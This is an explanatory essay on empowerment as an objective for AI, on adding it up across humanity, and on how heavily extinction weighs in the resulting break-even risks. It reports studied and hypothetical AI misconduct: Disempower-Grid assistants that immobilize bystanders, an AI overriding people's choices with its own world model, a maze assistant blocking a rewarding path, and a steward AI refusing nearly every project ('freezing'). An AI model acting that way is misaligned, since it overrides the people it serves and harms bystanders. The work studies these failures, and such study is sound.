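# Adding up human empowerment across civilization, and how much extinction should count

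## What is empowerment, and what does it mean to add it up over humanity?

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how many different outcomes a person can reliably bring about. It is measured in bits, and each doubling of the options adds one bit, so a person with two reliable options has 1 bit and a person with a thousand has about 10. Researchers in artificial life introduced the measure in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for simulated organisms and robots. Some of them, and later some writers on AI safety, proposed it as a goal for AI systems that serve people. Such a system would keep a person's options wide and let them choose, so it would not need to work out what they want.

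Most of this work considers one person. Extending it to humanity requires a way to combine people's empowerment scores, and the choice has large practical consequences. If the scores are added up, human extinction permanently sets the total to zero. For an AI system trying to raise that total, a small risk of extinction could therefore outweigh a project that gives billions of people many more options. How small that risk could be, and whether another way of combining the scores would give a more sensible answer, depend partly on how the scores are defined.

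### How the measure works

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) began *Empowerment* by observing that very different creatures seek situations that give them more options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time and so more places to go, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Players of the board game Othello made a breakthrough in strategy when they learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

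The obvious way to make this exact is to count the actions a person can take. Klyubin and colleagues saw two faults in that: different actions can have the same result, and the same action can have different results. So they turned to the theory of communication channels. Treat a sequence of n actions as a message that the person sends into the world, and what the person senses n steps later as the message that comes back. The mutual information between the two, written I, is the average number of bits that the received message contains about the sent one. It varies with how often the sender uses each possible message, and the highest value that any pattern of use can reach is the capacity of the channel. Empowerment is that capacity:

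$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

Here A stands for the actions, S for the later sensor reading, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions p on the possible action sequences. The value is zero when nothing the person does affects what they sense later.

Suppose somebody stands in a hall with eight doors, and each door always opens on a different room. The person can reach eight distinguishable outcomes, and the base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3, so they have 3 bits of empowerment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, state the general rule that when nothing is left to chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses that events can take. If the eight doors led in pairs to only four rooms, the person would have 2 bits.

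Unreliable doors lower the figure too. Say each door leads to its own room nine times in ten, and otherwise to one of the other seven at random. The capacity is then about 2.25 bits, which is worth a little less than five reliable doors. If the doors work only half the time it drops to 0.6 bits, and if every door is equally likely to lead anywhere it is zero. (The door figures are an original illustration, worked from the standard formula for a channel whose errors are spread evenly.)

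The maximization in the definition makes empowerment depend on the choices available to the agent rather than how often it uses them. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. If the agent picks evenly among all 100, it rarely takes the odd one out, and the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit. The capacity is a full bit, equivalent to two distinct choices, because the agent could use the odd action half the time.

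These choices count even if nobody exercises them. In *Empowerment – an Introduction*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that empowerment measures only an agent's potential influence on the world. An agent that maximizes its own empowerment may therefore prefer to stand where it could jump off a cliff, but never jump. If its footing is uncertain, it will stay a little back from the edge.

Whoever does the calculation chooses the time horizon, which is the length n of the action sequence. A robot with a horizon of a few seconds can account for a falling brick, but it would need a vastly longer one to make sense of a law that restricts people now for the sake of the environment later. For a whole civilization, the horizon determines whether the calculation includes an extinction risk some decades away.

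Another objection is that empowerment counts outcomes regardless of whether anyone wants them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximizing empowerment can prefer an interface with huge influence over things irrelevant to all of the user's possible goals to one that would let the user attain every goal. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead measure power by the goals a person could attain. They combine people's scores with a formula, the fair power rule, that gives the most weight to the least powerful. In the simplest cases the two measures agree. A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits on both.

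### Why give an AI this goal

Salge and Polani argued for using empowerment to guide robots in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017). The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. But robots don't understand the word "harm", and human lawyers argue over its meaning case by case. Salge and Polani suggested that a robot could produce much of the same behaviour without any language by choosing actions that keep the nearby human's empowerment high.

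In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam keeps a person from passing. The beam doesn't harm the robot, whose body can block it. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot designed to maximize that empowerment would stand there. It would do so only when the person is close enough to walk through, since otherwise the beam doesn't affect what the person can reach. The robot doesn't need to be told to help or to know where the person is heading, but it does need a model of what the person can do and perceive and how the world will respond, which Salge and Polani admit is not trivial.

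A dead or broken agent can't influence anything, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that tries to preserve its own empowerment will therefore avoid being destroyed, without any added penalty. Salge and Polani make this point mainly about a robot's own survival, but the calculation is the same for a person's empowerment.

Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) applied the idea to very powerful AI. His argument rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any long-term aim makes the same intermediate things worth having, such as health, wealth, knowledge and time. If so, an AI need not learn a detailed model of human values. "It simply needs to empower us," Cannell wrote. Like many later authors, he preferred to measure control over states of the world rather than over sensor readings, because an agent can gain a great deal of control over its own senses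 from something as trivial as a mirror. He also noted that an agent about to die has almost no empowerment left.

One commenter on Cannell's essay expected such an AI to want people to pile up resources and never spend them, and asked what would stop it from brainwashing someone into being better at acquiring power. Cannell agreed that planning for the long term favours saving over spending. He suggested giving the near future more weight, or using learned human values for short-term matters. He also thought a superhuman AI would find it easier to create wealth for people than to change the people themselves.

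Another critic pointed out in an online exchange that people often give up options for safety, and are right to, as when they put a fence at the top of the stairs. Cannell replied that the fence is a case of empowerment, because death and disability take away more options than anything else could. Cannell added that if a child does not understand the fence, the AI should calculate empowerment with its own, better model of the world and put the fence up.

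That is hard to argue with in the case of stairs, since the child loses one option of little value and keeps all the rest. But the same reasoning would let an AI close off a path to anyone, child or adult, whenever its own model predicts enough danger at the end, whether or not they agree. A small experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, which Cannell describes, shows how protection can go wrong. They had a simulated assistant maximize the choices open to another agent, the leader, in a maze. With a long enough planning horizon, the assistant opened a door for the leader and then got out of the way. With a short one, it blocked the leader from entering a tunnel because there were few possible moves inside, even though a high reward lay at the end.

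### From one person to everybody

There are two natural ways to extend empowerment from one person to humanity. Total human empowerment is the sum of every person's empowerment, each calculated separately. Joint empowerment is the capacity of the channel from everyone's actions, taken together as those of a single agent, to the later state of the world.

When people do not interfere with each other, the two figures are the same. If two people each have a hall with eight reliable doors, each has 3 bits, for a total of 6. As a pair they can bring about 8 × 8 = 64 combinations of rooms, and the base-2 logarithm of 64 is also 6. The figures match because the numbers of options multiply, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The same holds for any number of people and for unreliable doors, provided that no one's actions affect anyone else's outcome and chance affects each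 person independently.

Now suppose the two people are at the top and bottom of a staircase, each next to a switch for the same light. Flipping either switch changes whether the light is on or off. (This is again an original illustration, and it assumes that the light is the only outcome that counts.) The light has two states, so together they can control at most 1 bit. Their separate scores depend on what each assumes about the other. If each assumes the other will leave the switch alone, each has full control and scores 1 bit, so the sum is 2 bits, twice what there is to control. If each assumes the other flips at random, neither can determine whether the light ends up on or off, so both score zero and the sum is zero.

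The sum can therefore be too high or too low when people compete over one thing, and it has no definite value until we specify how everyone else will behave. It can also miss what people can do only together. For example, a safe that opens only when two people turn their keys at once gives the pair 1 bit of empowerment, but gives each person 0 bits if each expects the other to stay home.

Salge and Polani describe control over a shared variable as a limited resource, so if one agent has all of it, the other has none. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) works out the mathematics for two agents acting on one environment. It compares the pair's capacity when they choose independently with their capacity when they coordinate. Coordination never lowers the pair's capacity and sometimes raises it. In a numerical search over a space of about 1.5 million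 simple channels, with two actions for each agent and four possible results, coordination never more than doubled the capacity, but there is no proof that this limit always holds. The paper also finds that when one agent exerts as much influence as it can, the other can usually exert less.

Joint empowerment is a high estimate for humanity because it assumes that eight billion people could coordinate perfectly. Adding up individual empowerment doesn't require that assumption, but the total still depends on what each person's score assumes about everyone else's actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) notes that most earlier work dealt with single agents, and it makes this assumption explicit. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise on its own channel and adjusts to them until no agent can gain by adjusting further.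 With two mechanically coupled pendulums, each seeking its own empowerment, cooperation emerged when the two were about equally strong, but one dominated when they were unequal.

Interaction does not always reduce empowerment, however. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv placed two agents on a small grid where neither could move into the other's space, and varied the size of their bodies. The agents' empowerment rose as they obstructed each other more, but fell when their bodies were so large that they mostly collided. Empowerment was also higher when each agent could sense more of the other's position. An agent's effect on another seems to count as an outcome too, as long as the agent can perceive it.

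### What happened when an assistant served two people

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of small simulated worlds, called Disempower-Grid, to test how an AI assistant affects people it is not there to serve. Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls, boxes and three agents: a user, a bystander and the assistant. The user and the bystander each head for a goal square, score a point when they reach it and then get a new goal elsewhere. The assistant learns by trial and error. In one version, its reward is the user's empowerment over a three-step horizon. In the other, it infers the user's goal and is rewarded for helping the user reach it. Neither reward takes the bystander into account.

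After training, Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's empowerment with its level alongside an assistant that acts at random. If it was lower, they counted the layout as one with disempowerment. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, 400 in all, and found these shares:

| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
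|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and immobilize the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The 27% to 96% range that Yang and colleagues report covers both objectives. For assistants that maximized the user's empowerment, the range was 27% to 56%. The 96% came from assistants that pursued the user's inferred goal and could hold the bystander still, which they did whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise to remove. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so assistants that used it had less to gain from holding the bystander still.

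Some of the harm came from neglect. In one layout, the bystander began the episode trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved it because the user's goal never appeared there. More capable assistants sometimes did less harm. Assistants that could move any box had more ways of helping the user, and under the empowerment objective they harmed the bystander less often than those that had to stand next to a box to move it.

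The obvious remedy is to include the bystander's empowerment in the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts, in which an agent had to pick up a key before its goal counted. In 106 of them, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. They then trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, with equal weights. They call this "joint empowerment", but in the terms used above it is the total, because it adds two individual scores. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts and showed no significant change in the other 48%. Across all 106, the bystander collected more reward than with the first assistant, and the user collected less.

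So in about half the cases, adding people up protected the person whom the assistant had ignored, but it left the user worse off. That is roughly what one would hope for from a sum, though the evidence is thin. The grids are tiny, the horizon is three steps, and the score is plain mutual information without the maximization, which is the shortcut that Jung, Polani and Stone warned about. Yang and colleagues point out that an assistant with many bystanders would have to know what actions are open to each of them, and that nobody can say what the right weights are. A bigger gap for the question of extinction is that nobody dies in Disempower-Grid. At worst, a bystander is stuck until the episode ends, so the assistant never had to weigh a gain for everyone against the permanent loss of everything.

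### The steward and the standard example

A hypothetical AI system, the steward, chooses or vetoes large projects to raise a score for all of humanity. A project might be a new energy source, a medical technology or a more powerful generation of AI. To compare projects, the steward needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines scores across people, times and uncertain outcomes into one number. The simplest rule adds the scores, weighting each outcome by its probability.

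Extinction is a special case in any such comparison because it is an absorbing state, which means the world can never leave it. A war or a depression lowers total human empowerment for a while, and then people rebuild. After extinction, the total is zero from then on. This holds whether the steward sums individual scores or treats humanity as one agent, because without people there are no actions, and a channel that nobody can use has zero capacity.

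A steward's veto is like the fence at the top of the stairs on a much larger scale, and it could block too much. Almost every big project carries some risk of extinction, however small. If the loss from extinction is large enough compared with any possible gain, the steward may refuse almost every project that adds to the risk, whatever its benefits. This is called freezing.

The standard example has 8 billion people with 30 bits of empowerment each. The 30 is illustrative, not measured. It corresponds to about a billion outcomes that a person could reliably bring about, since 2 to the power of 30 is roughly 1.07 billion. In the example, a project would permanently double everyone's options, which adds one bit and takes each person from 30 bits to 31, but it would carry a one-off risk of extinction.

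The example assumes that people do not interfere with one another, so their joint empowerment equals the sum of their individual empowerment. Real people share roads, land and a climate, so their joint empowerment must be lower than the sum of what each could do if everyone else stayed still. The comparison would not change if crowding reduced the total by the same proportion before and after the project. But if the new options interfered with one another more than the old ones did, as when everyone gets a second car and no new roads are built, the project would be worth less than it seems.

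If we simply add up everyone's empowerment, the project raises the total from 240 billion bits to 248 billion, a gain of about 3.3%. Extinction would eliminate all 240 billion bits, along with all the empowerment people would have had in later years.

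## Why does extinction weigh so heavily in the total?

The steward has to decide how much extinction risk those extra 8 billion bits are worth. Suppose that refusing the project leaves a total of V₀, success raises it to V₁, and extinction lowers it to Vₓ. If extinction has probability p, the expected total from going ahead is (1 − p)V₁ + pVₓ. A steward that maximizes the expected total should go ahead whenever this is more than V₀. The two are equal at the break-even risk, p*:

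$$p^* = \frac{V_1 - V_0}{V_1 - V_x}$$

The numerator is what humanity gains if the project succeeds, and the denominator is the difference in total human empowerment between success and extinction. Since extinction sets that total to zero, the formula simplifies to 1 − V₀/V₁, which depends only on the ratio of the two totals.

In the standard example V₀ is 240 billion bits and V₁ is 248 billion, so p* is 8/248 = 1/31, or about 3.2%. This and the other figures for the standard example are original calculations, which assume a one-off risk and no danger of extinction if the steward refuses. Population size cancels out because each person stands to gain one bit and lose 31.

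A 3.2% risk of killing 8 billion people amounts to about 258 million expected deaths. That is a very large loss to risk in order to double everyone's options, so a steward that adds up bits is not always timid. Small changes to the calculation can make it far more timid or far more reckless.

### Bits and options

If the steward counts options instead of bits, each person goes from about 1 billion options to about 2 billion, the total doubles, and p* rises to 50%. The people, the project and the danger are the same as before, but the steward would now accept up to a 50% risk of human extinction.

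The difference comes from the logarithm. A person with 30 bits has as many options as you get by doubling one thirty times. A thirty-first doubling would add about as many options as the first thirty combined, but only one bit, the same as each earlier doubling. A steward that counts bits would therefore accept a 50% risk of extinction only for a project that doubled everyone's bits from 30 to 60, which means multiplying their options by about a billion.

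Changing from bits to options can therefore change p*, unlike changing from miles to kilometres. Multiplying all three totals by the same number, or adding the same number to each, leaves p* the same, but taking their logarithms generally doesn't. The logarithm builds in a view about how much danger is worth accepting for more options. Empowerment is measured in bits because the capacity of a communication channel is, but nothing in information theory supports that view of danger.

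The gap grows when the steward treats humanity as a single agent. If humanity could open or close a giant sunshade in orbit, and this doubled the number of outcomes people could bring about together, joint empowerment would rise by one bit from about 2.4 × 10¹¹ bits. The break-even risk p* would then be about 4 × 10⁻¹² (4 in a trillion). A project that doubled the options of only one person would have the same break-even risk.

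| Project | What the steward counts | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every person's options | Each person's options, added up | 50% |
| Doubles every person's options | Each person's bits, added up | 3.2% |
| Doubles every person's options | Humanity's joint options | Almost 100% |
| Doubles only humanity's joint options | Humanity's joint options | 50% |
| Doubles only humanity's joint options | Humanity's joint bits | 4 in a trillion |

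The "almost 100%" comes from multiplying people's options together. Doubling the options of each of 8 billion people multiplies the number of combinations by 2 to the power of 8 billion, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. A steward that counted those combinations would accept almost certain extinction for a tiny chance of doubling everyone's options.

The figure of 4 in a trillion is just as hard to defend. The sunshade could change the climate for everyone on Earth, but a steward that adds up bits would value its one extra bit at a thirtieth of the life of a person who has 30, because bits don't measure how much an outcome matters. Most real projects lie between the sunshade and the standard example. A project that doubled the options of a million people would have a break-even risk of about 1 in 240,000.

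The result also depends on the starting level. If people had 10 bits each, doubling their options would justify an extinction risk of up to 9%. If they had 100 bits, the limit would be 1%. The starting level depends partly on how finely the person doing the calculation chooses to distinguish outcomes. A sensor that distinguished a thousand times as many outcomes would add about 10 bits to every score and lower the break-even risk from 3.2% to 2.4%, even though nobody's life had changed.

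### When refusing means waiting

So far the calculation has covered a single moment. Counting a long future doesn't make the steward more cautious if the project can only be done now and its benefits last as long as humanity does. Over a million years, the loss from extinction and the gain from success are each a million times as large as they are over one year, so the break-even risk is still 1/31.

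A long future lowers p* when refusal only delays the gain. Suppose that if the steward refuses, a perfectly safe version of the project will arrive in 10 years. Going ahead now gives each person's place in the population one extra bit for 10 years, or 10 bit-years. Extinction would remove 31 bits a year for as long as humanity would otherwise have lasted. Over a million years that is 31 million bit-years, so p* is 10 divided by 31 million, or about 3 in 10 million. Over a billion years it is about 3 in 10 billion.

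These figures assume a constant population, no other extinction risk, and equal weight for every year. If the steward instead gives each year 1% less weight than the year before, p* is about 0.3%, roughly what it would be if the steward ignored everything after the first hundred years. This discounting changes p* by a factor of about ten thousand, though whether it is defensible is a separate question.

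The same arithmetic applies to a temporary gain. An extra bit that people lose after 10 years is worth almost exactly as much as one that arrives 10 years early. In both cases the steward is comparing a short-lived benefit with the whole future.

How much risk the steward should accept therefore depends on what it expects to happen after a refusal. If waiting will make the project safe, the steward should accept almost no risk now. If the danger will be just as great in 10 years and in a hundred, waiting gains nothing, and the steward should go ahead at any risk below 3.2%. A steward that kept wrongly expecting a safe version in another 10 years would refuse forever. Its bad forecasts would cause this freezing as much as the aggregation rule would.

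### Bostrom on delay and safety

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) made the same comparison for the settlement of space. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars, and assumed that around 10 billion people could live near an average one. Each second of delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

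Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care about safety rather than speed, even though this argument seems to favor speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By existential risk he meant the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

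The break-even formula gives the same figure. If the future lasts a billion years and little of value happens before settlement begins, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of the total value, which equals the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction. Delay loses a smaller share in the standard example, because people already have 30 of their 31 bits while they wait. If that future lasts a million years, avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk would be worth a delay of 310,000 years, nearly a third of the future.

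Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians. He also proposed a rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A steward that adds up empowerment over a very long future would come close to following this rule when deciding whether to proceed sooner or later. Speed would add so little value that it would affect the choice only when the options were almost equally safe.

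Bostrom's result depends on counting people who do not exist yet. He also considered the view that we mainly have obligations to people who already exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, not because it prevents new ones. If nobody alive today will live to benefit from space settlement, people would lose about 40 years of life each, on average, to extinction. Bostrom called that a large disaster but put it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and thought it would not dominate every other concern.

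He then pointed out that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit, for instance if doctors learned to reverse ageing. Someone who holds this view would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people will die of old age while they wait, and would put more emphasis on speed.

A steward could restrict its total in the same way. If it counted only people now alive, and each had 40 years left, a 10-year delay would cost 10 of the 1,240 bit-years that each could otherwise have. The break-even risk would be about 0.8%, more than 20,000 times what it is over a million years. (This original calculation uses Bostrom's average of 40 years and assumes that the project does not lengthen anyone's life.)

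### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

The majority would be right if we measured total human empowerment only at a single moment. If the survivors keep 30 bits each, the war that kills 99% lowers the total from 240 billion bits to 2.4 billion, and killing the rest removes only those last 2.4 billion. The step from peace to near-extinction is therefore 99 times as large as the step from near-extinction to extinction. A steward that looked only at the present would accept almost the same risk for the standard project whether failure killed everybody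 (3.23%) or 99% of people (3.26%).

Parfit disagreed because of how long the future could last. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, the part so far would be a fraction of a second.

Suppose the survivors of the 99% war take 1,000 years to recover, with the total at 1% of its old level until then and fully restored afterwards. Humanity loses the equivalent of 990 years of empowerment. Over a million-year future, extinction would cost it another 999,010, which is about a thousand times as much. With the same recovery time, the two steps are equal if humanity would otherwise have lasted just under 2,000 years, and for any longer future, extinction is the larger one. (These are original calculations, and they assume that recovery is certain. If the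 survivors might die out as well, part of the badness of extinction belongs to near-extinction too.)

Extinction weighs heavily in the total because it is an absorbing state, which means it can't be reversed. It therefore removes all the empowerment that a long future would have added. At any single moment, the total is barely lower under extinction than under near-extinction.

Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would mourn the loss of the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, because the highest achievements probably lie ahead. Total human empowerment reflects something like the utilitarians' reason, since it grows with the number of people and years. It doesn't reflect the other group's reason, because a century of great discoveries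 counts for no more than another century with the same number of options.

### How people judge the comparison

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most put them in that order. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They counted participants who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

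The test uses 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. The change also makes the test a little easier for Parfit's side, because someone who only counts deaths sees a ratio of four to one instead of 99 to one.

Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a catastrophe. The last described that future as a utopia without war, crime or depression. The table shows how many of the participants who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad.

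| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic comparison | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit had correctly predicted the answer to the basic question. The British sample had 1,251 people, and the same paper included a US replication with 855. Every result held up in the US sample except the one for sterility, where the difference from the basic version was no longer statistically significant.

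Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences unless something brings them to mind. This fits the arithmetic, since people who consider only the present find near-extinction almost as bad as extinction, and many change their answer when they think about the future. Still, half of the Britons and most of the Americans who read the reminder held the majority view. Two-thirds or more rejected that view only when they were promised a utopia, so for many people the value of the future seems to depend on its quality as well as its length.

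The 86% figure comes from only 71 people, split between two versions. The researchers recruited them through a newsletter and online groups for people with such concerns. The figure doesn't show whether they took up this work because of the belief or came to the belief through the work.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed new samples in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They asked again whether extinction would be bad, and 66% to 70% said yes, somewhat fewer than the 78% of Americans in the earlier research. They did not repeat Parfit's comparison, so their work does not test whether the main result replicates.

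Participants in the new studies also said how likely extinction would have to be this century to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, far above their median estimates of the actual likelihood, which were 5% and 15%. In another experiment, some participants first considered a threat to a city of a million people. This lowered the median threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not make them rank extinction higher against problems such as healthcare and homelessness. Training participants for 10 to 15 minutes in expected value, the method of multiplying each outcome's value by its probability, did not raise extinction's ranking either.

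These thresholds concern which problem to work on, not what risk to accept in return for a benefit, so they are not break-even risks. But they suggest that most people do not consider extinction so great a loss that even a small probability of it outweighs everything else. Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the participants rejected expected value, failed to apply it to extinction, or were already using something close to it. Whatever the explanation, a steward that followed a plain sum over a million years would be acting on a view of extinction that few of the people it serves seem to hold.

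### The case against putting survival first

Some philosophers who care greatly about the long-term future reject maxipok. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) separates two ways to improve the future: raising the chance that humanity survives this century without a catastrophe, and raising the value of the future if it does. MacAskill's illustrative numbers, which are close to his own views, are an 80% chance of survival and a future after survival that is on average only 10% as good as the best humanity could feasibly achieve.

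On those numbers, removing all risk of catastrophe adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible, without reducing the risk, adds 90 points of value with a probability of 80%, a gain of 72%. The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising the value of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk.

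The break-even formula gives a blunter version of that last comparison. If a project were certain to raise the value of the future permanently from 10% to 12.5% of the best feasible, then 1 − 10/12.5 comes to 20%, so the project would be worth an extra one-in-five risk of catastrophe. (This is an original calculation that treats catastrophe as worth zero. MacAskill does not recommend such a trade.)

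The factor of 36 compares complete solutions to the two problems, but nobody has a complete solution to either. It also depends heavily on the guess of 10%. MacAskill regards tractability (how much difference extra work would make) as the strongest objection to his view. He concludes only that improving the future is "in the same ballpark of priority" as securing it.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, the research group that also published MacAskill's essays, argues against maxipok more directly. In its example, terrorists could soon use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the extinction risk this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce the value of civilization by 5% at all future times. Maxipok favours the government. But if the future without the government is worth 100 if humanity survives,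 the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Forethought also published a shorter version of the argument, *Against Maxipok*.

Forethought divides the effect of any action into two parts. Existential impact is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value humanity's future would have had without the action. Trajectory impact is the change in the value of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe, multiplied by the new probability of avoiding it. The world government has an existential impact of +1 and a trajectory impact of −5, but Maxipok counts only the existential impact.

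A steward that adds up bits would also turn down that government. With 30 bits each and a 1% extinction risk, people can expect 29.7 bits, so the government is worth having only if it costs each of them less than 0.3 bits, or about 19% of their options. Halving everyone's options would cost a full bit. This is an original calculation for the standard population, and it assumes no other extinction risk. Under a plain sum, then, avoiding a permanent loss of freedom can justify some risk of extinction.

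Forethought argues that maxipok would be right if futures fell into two clusters, one with almost no value and one with very high value, and nothing we did could lead to anything in between. It calls this assumption Dichotomy. One defence is that any decent civilization will eventually converge on something close to the best possible. Forethought replies that a dictator with permanent power could take society almost anywhere, and might never learn what is good or might not care. Different groups could also divide up space and its resources, and some would use their share much better than others, so the value of the whole could lie anywhere between the extremes.

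The choice of unit affects this argument too. If 8 billion people each had a thousand times as many options as now, the total in bits would be only a third higher. Futures with similar populations therefore have fairly similar totals unless people lose most of their options, and extinction scores far below all of them. A steward that adds up bits builds some of Dichotomy into its score. If it counted options instead, the future with a thousand times as many would score a thousand times as high, and the difference between two surviving futures could easily be larger than the difference between survival and extinction.

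Another defence of maxipok is that only extinction has lasting effects. Empires and dictatorships fall, and in the long run it makes little difference which of them existed. If that is right, no project adds a permanent bit, and every gain should be treated like the 10-year delay, which had a break-even risk of 3 in 10 million. Forethought answers that other permanent effects are becoming possible. Advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against stored originals. Star systems might be so easy to defend that the first division of space would last. Forethought thinks a lasting change of this kind is at least as likely this century as human extinction.

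Nobody can settle that by looking at past institutions, since none of them had such tools. But the steward's decision depends more on this assumption than on any other. With the same one-bit gain and million-year future, the break-even risk is 3.2% if the gain lasts and would never otherwise come, and about a hundred thousand times smaller if the gain fades within a decade or would have come anyway by then.

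A plain sum leads a steward to accept large risks when the gain is permanent, is available only now, and is large compared with what people already have. More options seldom meet the last condition, because the logarithm shrinks them. More people meet it easily. A project that permanently doubled the population, with 30 bits for each person, would double the total and have a break-even risk of 50%. One that multiplied the population by ten, perhaps by settling other planets, would justify a 90% risk that everybody now alive would die. The figure approaches 100% as the population grows, so a plain sum has no risk ceiling short of certainty. (These are original calculations, and they assume that the new people do not reduce anyone else's options.)

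The steward would also accept more risk for a temporary gain if humanity had a short future anyway. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics uses a simple model with the same extinction risk in every century. If that risk is 20%, removing it entirely for this century is worth only five times the value of a single century. The people most pessimistic about humanity's chances therefore have less reason to treat each reduction in risk as astronomically valuable, unless they expect the danger to pass.

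## What happens when the total is made fair and averse to risk?

A steward that adds up bits ignores who gets them. It would take all 30 bits from one person if that gave one more bit to each of 31 others. Heitzig and Potham designed the fair power rule to prevent trades like this. They worried mainly that AI systems would disempower people, and they say little about extinction. But a steward that followed their rule would also be far more cautious about extinction. In the standard example, the break-even risk falls from 3.2% to about one in two billion.

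The calculation starts with a person's chance of attaining one possible goal. It then combines scores across that person's goals, across people, across time and across uncertain outcomes.

### From possible goals to one person's power

In this theory, a goal is any condition of the world that a person might want, such as living in Lisbon or owning a boat. The first quantity, C, measures the person's ability to attain it. C is 1 if the condition already holds and 0 if it has no chance of coming about. Otherwise, C is the probability that the person would attain the goal if they tried, discounted for delay. With a discount of 1% per time step, a goal the person is certain to attain in ten steps has a C of about 0.90.

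The probability comes from a model of how people behave, including their habits, their mistakes and what they expect of one another. As with empowerment, the steward doesn't need to know which goal the person has. Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of C from six axioms. They chose the discounted probability because it is the simplest of the several formulas that satisfy these axioms.

Individual power, I, combines the values of C for all the goals a person might have:

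$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

When every goal within reach is certain and immediate, this measure equals the logarithm of the number of goals, as with empowerment. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which makes unreliable goals count for less. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses with four different possible results puts four goals within reach, each with a probability of 50%. With ζ = 2, each goal counts as a quarter, so the sum is 1 and its logarithm gives the person 0 bits.

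Seven axioms lead to this formula. One requires that a goal equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which situation gives the person more power, so the formula adds up a separate term for each goal. Another requires that delaying every goal equally never changes which situation is better, which makes each term a power of C. The logarithm comes from an axiom that power in unrelated activities must add up, so a person with 3 bits of power in one and 2 in the other has 5 in all.

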